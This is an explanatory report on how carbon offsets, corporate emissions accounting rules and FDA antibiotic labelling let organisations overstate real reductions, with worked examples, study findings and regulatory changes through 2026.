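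Later evaluations with larger samples have also found partial gains alongside over-crediting. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. Only a minority of the sites showed statistically significant effects, and 19% of the projects met their reported targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*.

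Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations: both of West's, two by Guizar-Coutiño's group, Tang's and a new one of their own. The evaluations covered 44 projects, 45% of those producing credits by 2020. In 36 of them deforestation was lower than in the comparison forest, though the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. The projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5), so about 9% of the claimed total was real. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio falls to about 4. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had saved more forest than they claimed.

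They also report that the average project overclaimed by a factor of 4.1. This figure understates the overclaiming because it leaves out the eight projects where deforestation was higher than in the comparison forest, for which a ratio would be meaningless. The six evaluations share projects, forest maps and some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six unconnected studies. Probst and colleagues' estimate that about a quarter of avoided-deforestation credits were real rests partly on the same research. Estimates of the real share across these studies range from a tenth to a quarter, depending on which projects they include and how they average them.

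Swinfield and colleagues tried to trace the source of the excess in 17 projects. The developers had claimed to prevent the loss of 0.95% of the forest a year, but comparison with matched forest supported only 0.18%. Using the developers' reference regions instead of the matched forest accounted for 57% of the gap. Most of the rest came from the models that turned past losses into predictions. The modelling share is about 40%, or 78% assuming that the developers' maps of the reference regions detected less forest loss than the researchers' maps did. That assumed difference in maps would have narrowed the gap, which is why 57% and 78% can add up to more than 100%. The sample is small and the split is rough, but it suggests that a better reference region alone would not have fixed the baselines. The choice of methodology also mattered. For four projects, VM0006 gave estimates close to those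 from independent evaluations, but most projects used a methodology that gave substantially higher ones.

### The press investigation and Verra's reply

In January 2023 the *Guardian*, the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and the non-profit newsroom SourceMaterial published a nine-month investigation of Verra's forest credits. They reported that 94% of the credits they examined had no benefit to the climate. The journalists relied on West and colleagues' study, then a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

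According to Third World Network, a research and advocacy organisation, Verra disputed that the credits were worthless and questioned the study's methods, but recognised areas for improvement. Verra's longtime chief executive, David Antonioli, stood down in May. By August the price of an offset had fallen to about $2, from about $9 at the start of 2022, according to a Barclays report that Lang cites.

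The 94% figure is close to what the preprint implied for its 18 projects. It is less reliable as a description of forest credits in general, because West and colleagues chose six countries and did not select projects at random. "Worthless" also suggests that the projects did nothing, which the evaluations don't support. Julia Jones, a conservation scientist at Bangor University and a co-author of the 2026 synthesis, said in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "'bad credits' do not necessarily mean 'bad projects'". Buyers who wanted to help a forest may well have done so, but those who subtracted a tonne from their own emissions for every credit were mostly counting reductions that had not happened.

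### Which objections change the result

In December 2023, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues published the most detailed criticism of West's study, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, and called for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. Six of the 11 authors worked for Space Intelligence, a company that maps forests from satellite images, and another sat on an advisory group at Verra. Their technical points need an answer regardless of these interests. Swinfield and colleagues also have some interest in the dispute, since they favour wider use of evaluation methods, including their own.

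One objection concerns the forest data. West and colleagues used a global satellite dataset, Global Forest Change, whose creators warn against measuring areas by simply counting its pixels. Mitchard and colleagues show how errors in such data shrink the apparent effect of a project. If the satellites detect a proportion $R_d$ of real deforestation and wrongly report a proportion $R_f$ of intact forest as cleared, then for two areas of equal size:

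$$\text{measured difference} = (R_d - R_f) \times \text{true difference}$$

The dataset's creators estimated $R_d$ at 0.83 and $R_f$ at 0.002 in wet tropical forest, so a study there would miss about 17% of a project's benefit. Correcting for that would raise West's 6.1% to a little over 7%. Another study estimated the rates at 0.19 and 0.08 in drier parts of Africa, where a study would therefore miss 89% of the benefit. If those rates applied to all of West's African projects, their average saving would rise from about 412 hectares a year to more than 3,700. But the developers had predicted an average loss of only 2,700 hectares, so the correction is probably too large for at least some of those forests.

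Swinfield and colleagues, including West, tested a related claim that global datasets detect less deforestation than the maps developers commission for their own projects. In 36 project areas, a global dataset other than the one West used in 2023 showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, while the developers had reported 0.17%. The two figures were about equal when the researchers counted only lasting clearance and included forest that was already degraded. They couldn't repeat the test in the reference regions because project documents rarely report deforestation there. The test doesn't show that the dataset West used in 2023 was accurate, but it makes poor detection an unlikely explanation for the overcrediting, because evaluations that used the tested dataset also found overcrediting.

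Mitchard and colleagues' criticism of the comparison areas is stronger. Project 934 in the DRC protects dense rainforest, but three of its four comparison areas were in savanna woodland in the south of the country, and the fourth, in rainforest, was more than 600 kilometres away. The whole project area lay in a logging concession that the project existed to keep inactive, but none of the comparison areas lay in a logging concession. All the Colombian projects and two in Peru had comparison areas on the far side of the Andes, where farmers grow different crops for different markets. West and colleagues also left out distance to roads, which one review found to be the most important predictor of deforestation. For more than 80% of the projects, the synthetic control had less deforestation in the surrounding 10 kilometres than the project did, which would make the projects look worse than they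 were.

The test on pre-project years was also lenient. West and colleagues accepted a synthetic control if, by the end of those years, its forest loss differed from the project's by no more than 0.5% of the project's total area. Ten of the project areas had lost less than 0.5% before the project began, so a control could be wrong by more than 100% and still pass. Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. When they removed one filter used to select donor areas, seven sites switched from less deforestation than their control to more, or the reverse. One Colombian project went from losing 7,000 hectares less than its control to losing 2,500 hectares more.

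This makes it hard to trust the verdict of West and colleagues on any particular project, but their average result is more reliable because other methods reach similar conclusions. They also compared working projects with places that later became projects, which should share many of the features that attract developers, and found no significant effect. Mitchard and colleagues suggested matching small squares of land as a better method. The comparison of 17 projects described above used this method with different forest data, and the developers' claims were still about five times too high.

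Two of the objections concern arithmetic. West and colleagues divided the reductions they found by the 89 million credits that developers had predicted, rather than the roughly 65 million the projects had issued. They also included deforestation from before the projects began in one of the figures they used to convert hectares into credits. By Mitchard and colleagues' own calculation, fixing both mistakes raises the share of credits backed by real reductions from 6.1% to 9.8%. This is a sizeable correction, but buyers would still have paid for about ten tonnes of reductions for every tonne achieved.

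Mitchard and colleagues also note that the projects lost only 0.21% of their forest a year, while forests across the six countries lost 0.47%. They see this as a sign of success in places that were often at higher risk. The maps of the 17 projects suggest that location explains at least part of the difference. Projects tended to be more remote and more heavily forested than the regions their developers compared them with, and remote forest would probably have had low losses anyway.

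### Why a fixed average did not solve the problem in California

Improved forest management has a different baseline problem. California's programme sets the regional averages it uses, so developers can't inflate them. But owners can still choose which land to enrol, and the logging histories described earlier suggest that many owners chose forests whose carbon stocks were above average anyway.

Badgley and colleagues (2022) identified a separate fault in the averages. They concluded that California had systematically issued too many credits because it grouped forests that naturally hold different amounts of carbon. Suppose a group averages the equivalent of 300 tonnes of CO2 per hectare, but one type of forest in it naturally holds 360. The owner of that forest could earn credits for most of the 60-tonne difference because of the species that grew there.

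A newer Verra methodology, VM0045, compares each project with similar plots in national forest inventories and updates the comparison as those plots change. This is much closer to what independent evaluators do. In December 2025 Verra announced that 18,326 credits from a programme of family-owned forests in the Appalachian Mountains were the first under VM0045 to carry the Integrity Council's quality label.

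### Verra's replacement method

Verra published its new method for avoided deforestation, VM0048, on 27 November 2023. Developers no longer choose a reference region or predict their own forest losses. Data companies working for Verra estimate how much forest an entire country or state will lose, map where the risk is highest, and give each project a share of the expected loss as its baseline. If they expect a state to lose 100,000 hectares a year and a project's land carries 0.5% of the mapped risk, its baseline is 500 hectares a year. One project can't get a larger share without leaving less for the rest of the state. Baselines last six years instead of ten.

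This removes the biggest conflict of interest in the old system. But the estimate is still a prediction based on past averages, so it will be too high wherever deforestation is already falling. Swinfield and colleagues report that in places without such programmes, predictions of this kind have differed from actual losses by up to 100%. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026), a commentary from a firm that rates carbon credits, adds that developers still choose the figures for carbon per hectare and still measure deforestation inside their own projects.

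The risk maps also allow the selection problem seen in California. They often give little weight to who owns or controls the land, so a private forest with secure owners can look as threatened as neighbouring land that anyone can clear. A developer who enrols the safer forest would earn credits for protecting it from a threat it did not face.

Calyx Global compared the new maps with the old baselines of 15 established projects in Brazil and estimated that the projects would receive about 40% fewer credits on average. Almost half could lose 50% or more, some could lose 90%, and a few would gain slightly. A project that had overclaimed tenfold would need to lose about 90% of its credits, so a 40% cut would be far too small. These 15 may have overclaimed by less, and Calyx Global found that the maps agreed closely with its own assessments of risk.

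In April 2026 the first credits under VM0048 were still pending, so these figures were forecasts. The maps had taken a long time. Those for the Brazilian states of Pará and Mato Grosso became final in June 2025 and those for Peru in November, and by May 2026 Verra had added Colombia, Cambodia and one province of the DRC. All 97 existing projects of this type must eventually switch, but a project can issue one more batch of credits against its old baseline if it asks for verification before its map has been available for six months. Several did so, some perhaps because they needed the money too urgently to wait. Calyx Global expected only three of five projects seeking verification in Peru to use the new maps, and probably none of four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia.

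## Offsets, certificates and boundaries in company emissions accounts

A company that promises to cut its emissions tracks its progress in an emissions account, a yearly total it compiles itself. Thousands of companies follow the GHG Protocol, a set of standards that determine which emissions belong to which company. They were not designed to test whether a company has changed anything. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Technical Working Group Progress Update* acknowledges that these totals "don't directly represent changes in atmospheric emissions", although companies often use them in public as if they did.

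### Scopes and boundaries

The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and trucks. Scope 2 covers the generation of the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain, from the production of its raw materials to the use of the products it sells. One company's scope 3 emissions are another's scope 1, so adding up the full accounts of many companies would count the same tonnes several times.

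Before counting its emissions, a company has to set a boundary that determines which operations to include. It can count emissions from each operation in proportion to the share it owns (the equity share approach), or count all the emissions from operations it controls and none from the others. It can define control financially or by who runs the site.

Suppose two oil companies share a field that emits 100,000 tonnes a year. Company A owns 60% and runs the field, and company B owns 40%. If both use equity shares, A reports 60,000 tonnes in scope 1 and B reports 40,000. If both use operational control, A reports all 100,000. But if A uses equity shares and B uses operational control, A reports 60,000 tonnes and B reports none, so 40,000 tonnes are missing from scope 1. This is within the rules as long as each company applies its approach consistently. GHG Protocol notes that the choice of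 approach can have substantial consequences in the oil and gas industry, where one company often operates assets that several own.

### How to halve 100 units without cutting any

A hypothetical firm emits 100 units a year, 40 from fuel and 60 from electricity, and pledges to halve the total. It sells a plant whose boilers emit 10 units, then buys energy certificates to cover 40 of the 60 units from electricity. An energy certificate records that someone generated one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and its owner can sell it separately from the electricity. The firm now reports 30 units from fuel and 20 from electricity, or 50 in total, and announces that it has kept its pledge. If the plant's new owner runs it as before, and the wind farms that sold the certificates would have produced the same power anyway, global emissions are unchanged.

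The firm may sell the plant and count the certificates, but the rules don't normally allow it to compare the resulting 50 with the original 100. Under the GHG Protocol, a company must recalculate its base-year emissions after a significant structural change, which includes mergers, sales of plants and outsourcing. Because the plant was emitting in the base year and now belongs to someone else, the firm should remove its emissions from the base year too. That lowers the base year to 90 and the target to 45. The firm has missed this target, though it could close the gap with certificates for five more units.

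If the firm closed the plant instead of selling it, it would keep its base-year emissions at 100, because the GHG Protocol treats a fall in production as a real fall in emissions. If it then bought the same goods from a supplier, that would count as outsourcing, and the recalculation rule would apply again.

The weak point is the word "significant", because the GHG Protocol lets each company choose its own threshold and the outside verifier only confirms that the company followed it. A firm that set its threshold at 15% of total emissions could sell the plant and keep the old base year. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity that sets criteria for company climate targets, is stricter. Its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 Criteria* (2026) require recalculation once changes add up to 5% of any one scope. The plant accounts for a quarter of the firm's scope 1 emissions,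 so the firm would have to recalculate. Selling the plant in small pieces wouldn't avoid this, because the changes are cumulative.

GHG Protocol may close this gap itself. In indicative polls recorded by GHG Protocol (2025), most members of a working group wanted the standard to set a numerical threshold, applied separately to each scope, but were split on whether to make it a requirement or a recommendation.

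The firm must also report its electricity emissions in a second way, the location-based method, which uses the average emissions of the local grid and ignores certificates. The method that counts certificates is called market-based. Depending on the choices it makes, the same firm can report any of these results:

| How the firm counts | Base year | Now | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original base year, certificates counted | 100 | 50 | 50% |
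| Recalculated base year, certificates counted | 90 | 50 | 44% |
| Recalculated base year, location-based electricity | 90 | 90 | 0% |
| Fuel only, recalculated base year | 30 | 30 | 0% |

A reader who found the third row would know the firm had changed very little, but a company can put the market-based total in its headline and the location-based total in an appendix.

### Absolute and intensity targets

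The firm's pledge to halve its total is an absolute target. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, such as per tonne of steel, and lets the total grow with the business. If output grows by a fraction $g$ and intensity falls by a fraction $i$, then:

$$\text{change in total emissions} = (1+g)(1-i) - 1$$

A steelmaker that cuts its emissions per tonne of steel by 30% over five years while its output grows by 8% a year raises its total emissions by about 3%. An intensity target can still be legitimate, because an efficient steelmaker that takes customers from a dirtier one will emit more itself while the industry emits less. Its higher emissions would count against it under an absolute target.

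SBTi's new standard allows intensity targets for scope 1, but larger companies that use them must also set a long-term target to cut scope 1 emissions to a small residual by 2050. All companies that use them must publish a plan for getting there when they submit the target.

Targets for the share of clean electricity raise the same problem. Suppose a data-centre company uses 100 units of electricity, 60 of them low-carbon. If its consumption grows by 20% a year for five years, it will use about 249 units. Even if 80% of that is low-carbon, it will use about 50 units of other electricity, up from 40. SBTi therefore requires larger companies that expect growth of more than 20% a year to set a target for scope 2 emissions as well as, or instead of, one for the clean share.

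SBTi also makes it harder for a company to choose a past year with unusually high emissions as its base year. The company must use the most recent year with comprehensive data unless that year doesn't reflect its structure and activities, in which case it must publish its reasons for choosing another.

### What an energy certificate changes

The market-based method can be internally consistent. A grid might supply 100 megawatt-hours, half from wind and half from gas, with the gas plants emitting 20 tonnes. Firm A uses 50 megawatt-hours and buys all the wind certificates, so it reports zero. Firm B uses the other 50. If B applies the emissions of the electricity that nobody has claimed (the residual mix), it reports all 20 tonnes and the accounts add up. If B applies the grid average, it reports only 10 tonnes, and the other 10 appear in nobody's market-based account. The current rules allow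 B to do this where no residual mix figure exists. Even when the accounts add up, the gas plants still emit 20 tonnes, and the certificates have only moved 10 of them from A's account to B's.

Certificates reduce emissions only if the money from them leads someone to build a wind or solar farm or keep one running. The best-known study of this, by Bjørn and colleagues in *Nature Climate Change* in 2022, covered 115 companies with SBTi-approved targets, using data they had disclosed to CDP. Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions* reports that most of the fall in the companies' reported scope 2 emissions between 2015 and 2019 came from certificates. The companies had reported a fall of about 31%, but the researchers put the real reduction closer to 10%, according to Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions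 drops*. The lower figure is barely compatible with keeping warming well below 2°C, whereas the reported one was compatible with limiting it to 1.5°C.

The researchers also projected that 42% of the scope 2 cuts the companies had pledged would not reduce actual emissions if accounting methods stayed the same, according to Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits*. SBTi replied that it knew of "growing concern about companies using low-impact instruments", Accounting Today's *Companies’ climate goals in jeopardy from flawed energy credits* reports.

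These figures are based on the assumption that the certificates don't affect how much renewable electricity is generated. That is probably close to true for cheap certificates from existing wind farms, but it would be wrong for any that helped finance new ones. The companies didn't necessarily achieve the 10% themselves, since location-based emissions also fall when a government or utility cleans up the grid.

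The two methods can give very different results for data-centre operators. For its 2024 financial year, Microsoft reported scope 2 emissions of about 0.26 million tonnes by the market-based method and nearly 10 million by the location-based one. Meta's figures for 2022 were 273 tonnes and more than 3.8 million tonnes. Both companies sign long-term contracts with wind and solar developers and buy the associated certificates. Some of those contracts very likely helped to get projects built, but readers can't tell how many from the gap between the two figures.

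The strongest argument for market-based accounting is that it gives companies more reason to sign long-term contracts for electricity, usually called power purchase agreements. A developer with a customer committed for ten or fifteen years can borrow against that income, which a developer selling certificates year by year can't easily do. Under a purely location-based system, a company that paid for a new wind farm would report almost the same emissions as a neighbour that did nothing. But the market-based method counts electricity as zero-emission whether the company bought certificates from a decades-old hydroelectric dam or signed a contract that got a new wind farm built.

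### The dispute over hourly matching

Under the present rules, a company can set solar power generated in July against electricity it uses on a January night. In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed that large companies match their certificates to their consumption hour by hour. The electricity would also have to be generated somewhere from which it could plausibly reach the company, a condition called deliverability.

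Suppose a data centre uses 10 megawatt-hours every hour, or 240 a day, and buys certificates from a solar farm that produces 30 megawatt-hours an hour for eight hours a day. The annual totals match, so the company reports 100% renewable electricity. Under a rule that required certificates to match consumption hour by hour, the figure would fall to 33%, because the solar farm runs for only eight hours out of 24. To raise it, the company would have to pay for batteries, wind power or another source that runs at night, which is what supporters of the rule want.

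GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of those who answered the survey. OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026) reports that 70% of the 909 respondents who answered the question on hourly matching gave it little or no support, and that only 12% of companies were in favour. Campaign groups and academics were split on hourly matching. Deliverability had more support than opposition among academics, campaign groups and government institutions.

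Many opponents said that the market-based method is meant to record what a company buys, so it doesn't require a physical connection to the power the company uses. Many also feared that expensive rules would drive companies out of a voluntary market, leaving less money for clean power. Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric were among those warning that tougher rules would slow the transition, according to Decarbon's *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol That Tougher Scope 2 Reporting*. Supporters replied that demand finances new capacity only if buyers have to find power at the times and places where it is scarce. Some wanted to go further by counting only power from newer projects.

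The consultation can't settle which side is right about the effect on emissions. Companies had reason to oppose the rule, since they would bear its costs and many would have to report higher emissions. But they would also decide whether to keep buying, so their warning that they would buy less may be accurate even if it is self-interested. The proposal would have exempted most organisations, let existing contracts keep their status, and allowed companies without hourly data to use standard consumption profiles. GHG Protocol reports that some respondents thought these compromises would severely weaken the rule, while others thought it would still be too burdensome.

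In July 2026, the board that oversees the standard asked its working group to develop several market-based approaches that reflect different views of how a company can have an effect. Nellissery and Todea (2026), in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, report that the next public consultation is not expected before the second quarter of 2027. Annual matching remains the rule until the revision is finished.

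### How a company becomes "carbon neutral"

A company can use carbon credits to claim neutrality without changing its emissions account. It decides what the claim covers (a product, a flight, or its scope 1 and 2 emissions), adds up the emissions inside that boundary, subtracts those covered by energy certificates, and buys credits for the rest. Once the registry has retired the credits, the company calls the product or itself carbon neutral.

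The firm that reports 50 units could therefore buy credits for 50 units and claim to have reached zero. If about 16% of those credits represented real reductions, as Probst and colleagues found for the credits they examined, the real reduction would be 8 units. Actual emissions, excluding scope 3, would have fallen from 100 units to 92.

In Kyoto University's *Demand for low-quality credits undermines the voluntary carbon market* (2024), Trencher and three co-authors tracked the credits that the 20 largest buyers retired between 2020 and 2023 in the registries of Verra's programme, the UN's Clean Development Mechanism and Gold Standard. The buyers included oil companies, airlines, carmakers and logistics firms, and all but one had a net-zero target. Together they accounted for more than a fifth of all retirements. They got 87% of their credits from project types at higher risk of overstating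 emission reductions, and none could claim that a substantial portion of its credits met well-known quality standards. Many had deliberately looked for cheap credits, most of which came from projects that began a decade or more earlier.

We Mean Business Coalition's *Demand for low-quality offsets by major companies undermines climate integrity of the VCM* describes the 87% as "unlikely to create additional emission reductions". This overstates the evidence, because the figure is based on project types, not on measurements of what each project achieved. Ranking buyers by the number of credits they retired also over-represents those who buy cheap credits. Smaller buyers may have been more careful, but the 20 largest account for enough of the market that their choices matter regardless.

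### Whether buyers cut their own emissions

Companies that buy credits argue that they are paying for cuts beyond their own. WBCSD's *What the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2 means for businesses* (2026) notes that even a company on an ambitious path keeps emitting for years before it reaches net zero. An airline can't replace its fleet next year, but it can pay someone to protect a forest or destroy a waste gas. If the credits are good and the company cuts its own emissions as fast as it would have without them, less greenhouse gas ends up in the atmosphere.

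The buyer study shows that the first condition often fails. Buying old credits also does little to help new projects, although developers may be more willing to start one if credits from earlier projects sold.

The evidence on the second condition is mixed. In 2023, the data firm Trove Research reported that companies using large numbers of credits were cutting their own emissions about twice as fast as companies that used none. This counts against the idea that buyers generally use credits to avoid cuts. But companies that buy credits probably already care more about climate targets, or face more pressure over them, and might have cut just as fast without the credits. Some of their reported cuts could also come from energy certificates.

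The research review *Carbon credit markets*, from 10 New Insights in Climate Science, describes concern about a "delay effect", in which companies put off or weaken their own emissions cuts because they can buy credits instead. The review concludes that credits won't replace internal cuts at most companies, but could divert considerable funds from those cuts at large polluters such as airlines. An analysis of oil majors found that they used credits to legitimise continuing to produce and sell conventional fuels. This isn't quite evidence that they would have produced less without credits.

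The effect of offsets is clearer where the law puts a price on emissions. According to a commentary in *Nature*, summarised in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *How offsets are hampering decarbonisation and undermining carbon markets* (2025), about 40% of carbon pricing schemes let companies use offsets, and poor offsets lower the carbon price, which weakens the incentive to cut emissions. Under a voluntary pledge, a company could also do nothing, so a cheap credit may replace an expensive cut at one company, while another might not have cut its emissions even without credits.

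### The courts and the European Union

Courts have begun to limit what companies can say about offsets. In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against the sweet maker Katjes, which had advertised its production as climate neutral in a food-trade newspaper. Readers could take the term to mean either that the company had cut its emissions or that it had paid for offsets. The court held that the company had to explain which in the advertisement itself, and that a link to a website was not enough. It also held that cutting and offsetting emissions are not equivalent, because cutting them takes priority in protecting the climate.

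In August 2025, a regional court in Frankfurt stopped Apple from advertising some of its watches in Germany as CO2-neutral. Apple relied partly on credits from eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay, but the project's leases on three-quarters of the land ran only until 2029. The court thought consumers would expect the carbon to stay stored for much longer. In March 2024, an Amsterdam court had ruled that the airline KLM overstated the benefits of measures such as planting trees.

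These cases depended on how companies worded and supported particular claims. A company with better credits and a clearer explanation might have won. European Union Directive 2024/825 goes further and bans any claim that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive climate impact if the claim relies on offsetting, however good the credits are. The directive required member states to apply the new rules from 27 September 2026.

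A company can still advertise that it pays for climate projects, provided it doesn't present the payments as making its product neutral. The specific ban covers claims about products, including services such as flights, but not claims about a company as a whole. A firm could therefore try to move the word "neutral" from its packaging to its company report, though the general rules against misleading consumers may still apply there. A separate rule in the directive requires companies that advertise future environmental performance to publish a detailed plan and have an independent expert check it regularly.

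### The revised Science Based Targets standard

More than 11,000 companies have set targets through SBTi, according to *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (Watson, 2026). Version 2.0 of the standard came out in June 2026 and takes effect in February 2027, though companies can keep setting targets under the old version until 31 January 2028.

Neither version lets a company count carbon credits towards its emissions targets. Version 2.0 instead offers public recognition to companies that take responsibility for the emissions they still produce. Hans and Mooldijk (2026) list three levels of recognition in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, covering 1%, 10% and 100% of those emissions. A company at the highest level sets aside $80 for each tonne it emits, far more than the price of the cheapest credits. It uses the money to buy verified reductions or removals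 that match its emissions, and spends the rest on other climate work. From 2035, larger companies must also support the removal of carbon dioxide equal to at least 1% of their emissions.

The new version makes it harder for the firm to halve its emissions only on paper. The old version let a company set a joint target for scopes 1 and 2, so certificates for electricity could make up for fuel it went on burning. Version 2.0 requires a separate target for each scope. Once the firm had recalculated its base year to account for the sold plant, its scope 1 emissions would be 30 both before and after, so it would have made no progress on its scope 1 target.

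The firm could still report 67% low-carbon electricity, because its certificates cover 40 of its 60 units and the standard still accepts certificates bought separately from the electricity. The certificates must come from a region that can deliver power to the company, and from a generator built or re-equipped in the last 15 years. The age limit excludes most old dams but allows a ten-year-old wind farm that would have kept running anyway. However, the firm could no longer present the result as a cut in emissions. Version 2.0 allows that description only for changes in the company's physical inventory, which uses the location-based method and would still show electricity emissions of 60.

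Earlier drafts would have required large electricity users to phase in hourly matching from 2030. SBTi dropped the requirement, but larger companies must still report their hourly-matched share in any grid region where they use at least 10 gigawatt-hours a year. SBTi will recognise companies that reach 50%, a threshold that rises to 90% from 2035. Hans and Mooldijk call this a missed opportunity and say the science is clear that hourly matching is essential, but the split among academics in the GHG Protocol consultation suggests the question is less settled. They are more persuasive in their wider complaint that the standard offers too many ways to set a target, especially for scope 3, so two companies in the same industry can hold the same approval for very different promises. This has already happened under the old version, when SBTi approved the targets of both Shein and H&M, although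 Hans and Mooldijk think Shein's climate strategy has much less integrity.

SBTi previously only approved companies' targets, but it will now also assess their progress at the end of each five-year cycle. Neither SBTi nor the bodies that carry out its assessments will independently verify the emissions data. Larger companies must hire an outside firm to check it, but only to the level that auditors call limited assurance. Companies pursue their targets on a "best-efforts basis", so a company that falls short can explain why, set a new target and stay in the programme. This could make companies more willing to report missed targets, which few do voluntarily, but it also means that missing a target may have few consequences.

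## Antibiotic growth promotion relabelled as disease prevention

A farm can change the recorded purpose of an antibiotic given to livestock from growth promotion to disease prevention, much as a company can improve its emissions account by changing which tonnes it counts.

Farmers give antibiotics to animals that are not sick either to make them gain weight faster or use feed more efficiently (growth promotion), or to stop an expected infection (disease prevention). Both uses expose bacteria to the drugs, and bacteria that survive can spread resistance to people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves animal drugs, calls an antibiotic "medically important" if doctors also rely on it or closely related drugs.

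### Why the two uses are hard to tell apart

FDA approves antibiotics for food animals under four kinds of claim: disease treatment, disease control, disease prevention, and faster weight gain or better feed efficiency. A coalition of industry groups listed them in a letter to Congress published by the American dairy farmers' federation (NMPF, 2012). Farmers could give drugs with any of the four claims to whole herds or flocks in feed.

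Treatment is fairly easy to recognise because some of the animals are ill. Prevention and growth promotion are harder to tell apart because in both cases the whole herd can be healthy, the dose is often low, and feeding can go on for months. Pew Charitable Trusts, an American non-profit that campaigned for tighter rules, gives the example of a chlortetracycline product for pigs in *Gaps in FDA's Antibiotics Policy* (2014). FDA had approved it at 10 to 50 grams per ton of feed to promote growth and at 50 to 100 grams to prevent disease. A farmer who mixed in 50 grams was within both ranges, and an inspector could not have told from the feed or the pigs which purpose it served.

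The effects probably overlap as well. The Animal Health Institute, which represents animal drug makers, told FDA in comments on its draft policy that growth promoters "almost assuredly" help to control and prevent disease too. If that is right, an antibiotic given for prevention at a similar dose probably makes some animals grow faster, whatever the farmer intended.

Some approved health claims also have a commercial purpose. Cattle on a grain-heavy diet often develop liver abscesses, and American feedlots may give them continuous low doses of the antibiotic tylosin to reduce the number. The FDA counts this use as a disease claim. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Drug label refinements for animal antibiotic use* (2016) argues that the feeding regime causes most of the problem, and that the drug's main benefit is to save money on livers that inspectors would otherwise condemn.

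### The voluntary plan

In 1977 FDA proposed mandatory restrictions on penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed, but it never acted on the proposals and withdrew them in 2011, according to *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Farm Forward. In December 2013 FDA issued Guidance for Industry 213, which asked drug companies to remove growth promotion from the labels of medically important antibiotics given in feed or water, and to require a veterinarian's approval for the remaining uses.

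The companies had no legal duty to agree, but all of them had done so by June 2014, according to FeedNavigator's *'The issue of disease prevention is a very large loophole'*. Farmers then had to follow the new labels, because American law prohibits using medicated feed in ways the label doesn't allow. The FDA considers the plan to have been complete since January 2017.

FDA kept prevention claims on the labels. In a presentation for the Animal Health Institute, Carnevale (2017) says this was to protect animal health and welfare, since an outbreak can put hundreds or thousands of animals at risk. Michael Hansen, a scientist at the advocacy group Consumers Union, told FeedNavigator in 2015 that keeping the claims was a very large loophole. He also questioned how much oversight to expect from veterinarians who work for the livestock companies, or who might approve an order without ever seeing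 the farm.

### One product before and after

Pig farmers can buy a feed additive that combines two antibiotics, tylosin and sulfamethazine. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Tylosin and sulfamethazine* lists the additive's approved conditions of use as of March 2015. FDA's *New Animal Drugs for Use in Animal Feed* (2016), the rule that put many of the voluntary label changes into effect, lists the revised conditions.

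| Condition of use | March 2015 | From 30 December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| First indication listed | "Maintaining weight gains and feed efficiency" in pigs with atrophic rhinitis, a disease of the snout | Reducing the severity of the effects of atrophic rhinitis |
| Other main indications | Preventing swine dysentery; controlling some pneumonias | The same |
| Dose | 100 grams of each drug per ton of feed | The same |
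| Limit on how long to feed it | None | None |
| Before slaughter | Stop 15 days before | The same |
| Access | Over the counter | Only on a veterinarian's order, which lasts up to six months and allows no refills |

The reference to weight disappeared, but the dose and open-ended duration stayed the same. American pigs usually go to slaughter at about six months old, so one order could cover most of a pig's life. A veterinarian can specify a shorter period. The current regulation, in the government's online eCFR, still has the 2016 dose and wording.

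The tylosin label is only partly a case of growth promotion relabelled as prevention. The old label already covered preventing dysentery, and FDA treated maintaining weight gain during illness as a disease claim. Pew Charitable Trusts found 26 products with such weight-gain wording and noted that the guidance let companies keep it. The tylosin revision therefore removed more production wording than the guidance required, but left the feeding instructions almost unchanged.

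Requiring a veterinarian's order was a real change, because before 2017 farmers could buy the product without one. Some farmers probably stopped using it when they needed an order, but it's impossible to tell how many from the label.

### Why Pew counted 66 and the industry counted none

Pew Charitable Trusts reviewed the labels of all 287 products affected by Guidance 213 to see how widely growth promotion and disease prevention overlapped. Farmers could use 66 of the products to prevent disease in at least one species with no time limit, at doses entirely within the growth-promotion range. The FDA classed 29 of the 66 as critically important in human medicine and the other 37 as highly important.

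| What Pew found on the label | Products |
|---|---|
| Prevention dose entirely within the growth range, no limit on duration | 66 |
| Prevention dose entirely within the growth range, limited duration | 13 |
| Doses overlap in part | 4 |
| No overlap | 144 |
| Maintains weight gain during a vaguely described illness | 26 |
| Company had withdrawn the product | 34 |

The Animal Health Institute replied, "There is no loophole," in a statement quoted in Food Safety News' *Pew Analysis Highlights Gaps in FDA’s Animal Antibiotics Policy*. It said that only 17 of the approved applications with growth claims also had prevention claims, and that none of the 17 had both the same dose and the same duration for the two purposes.

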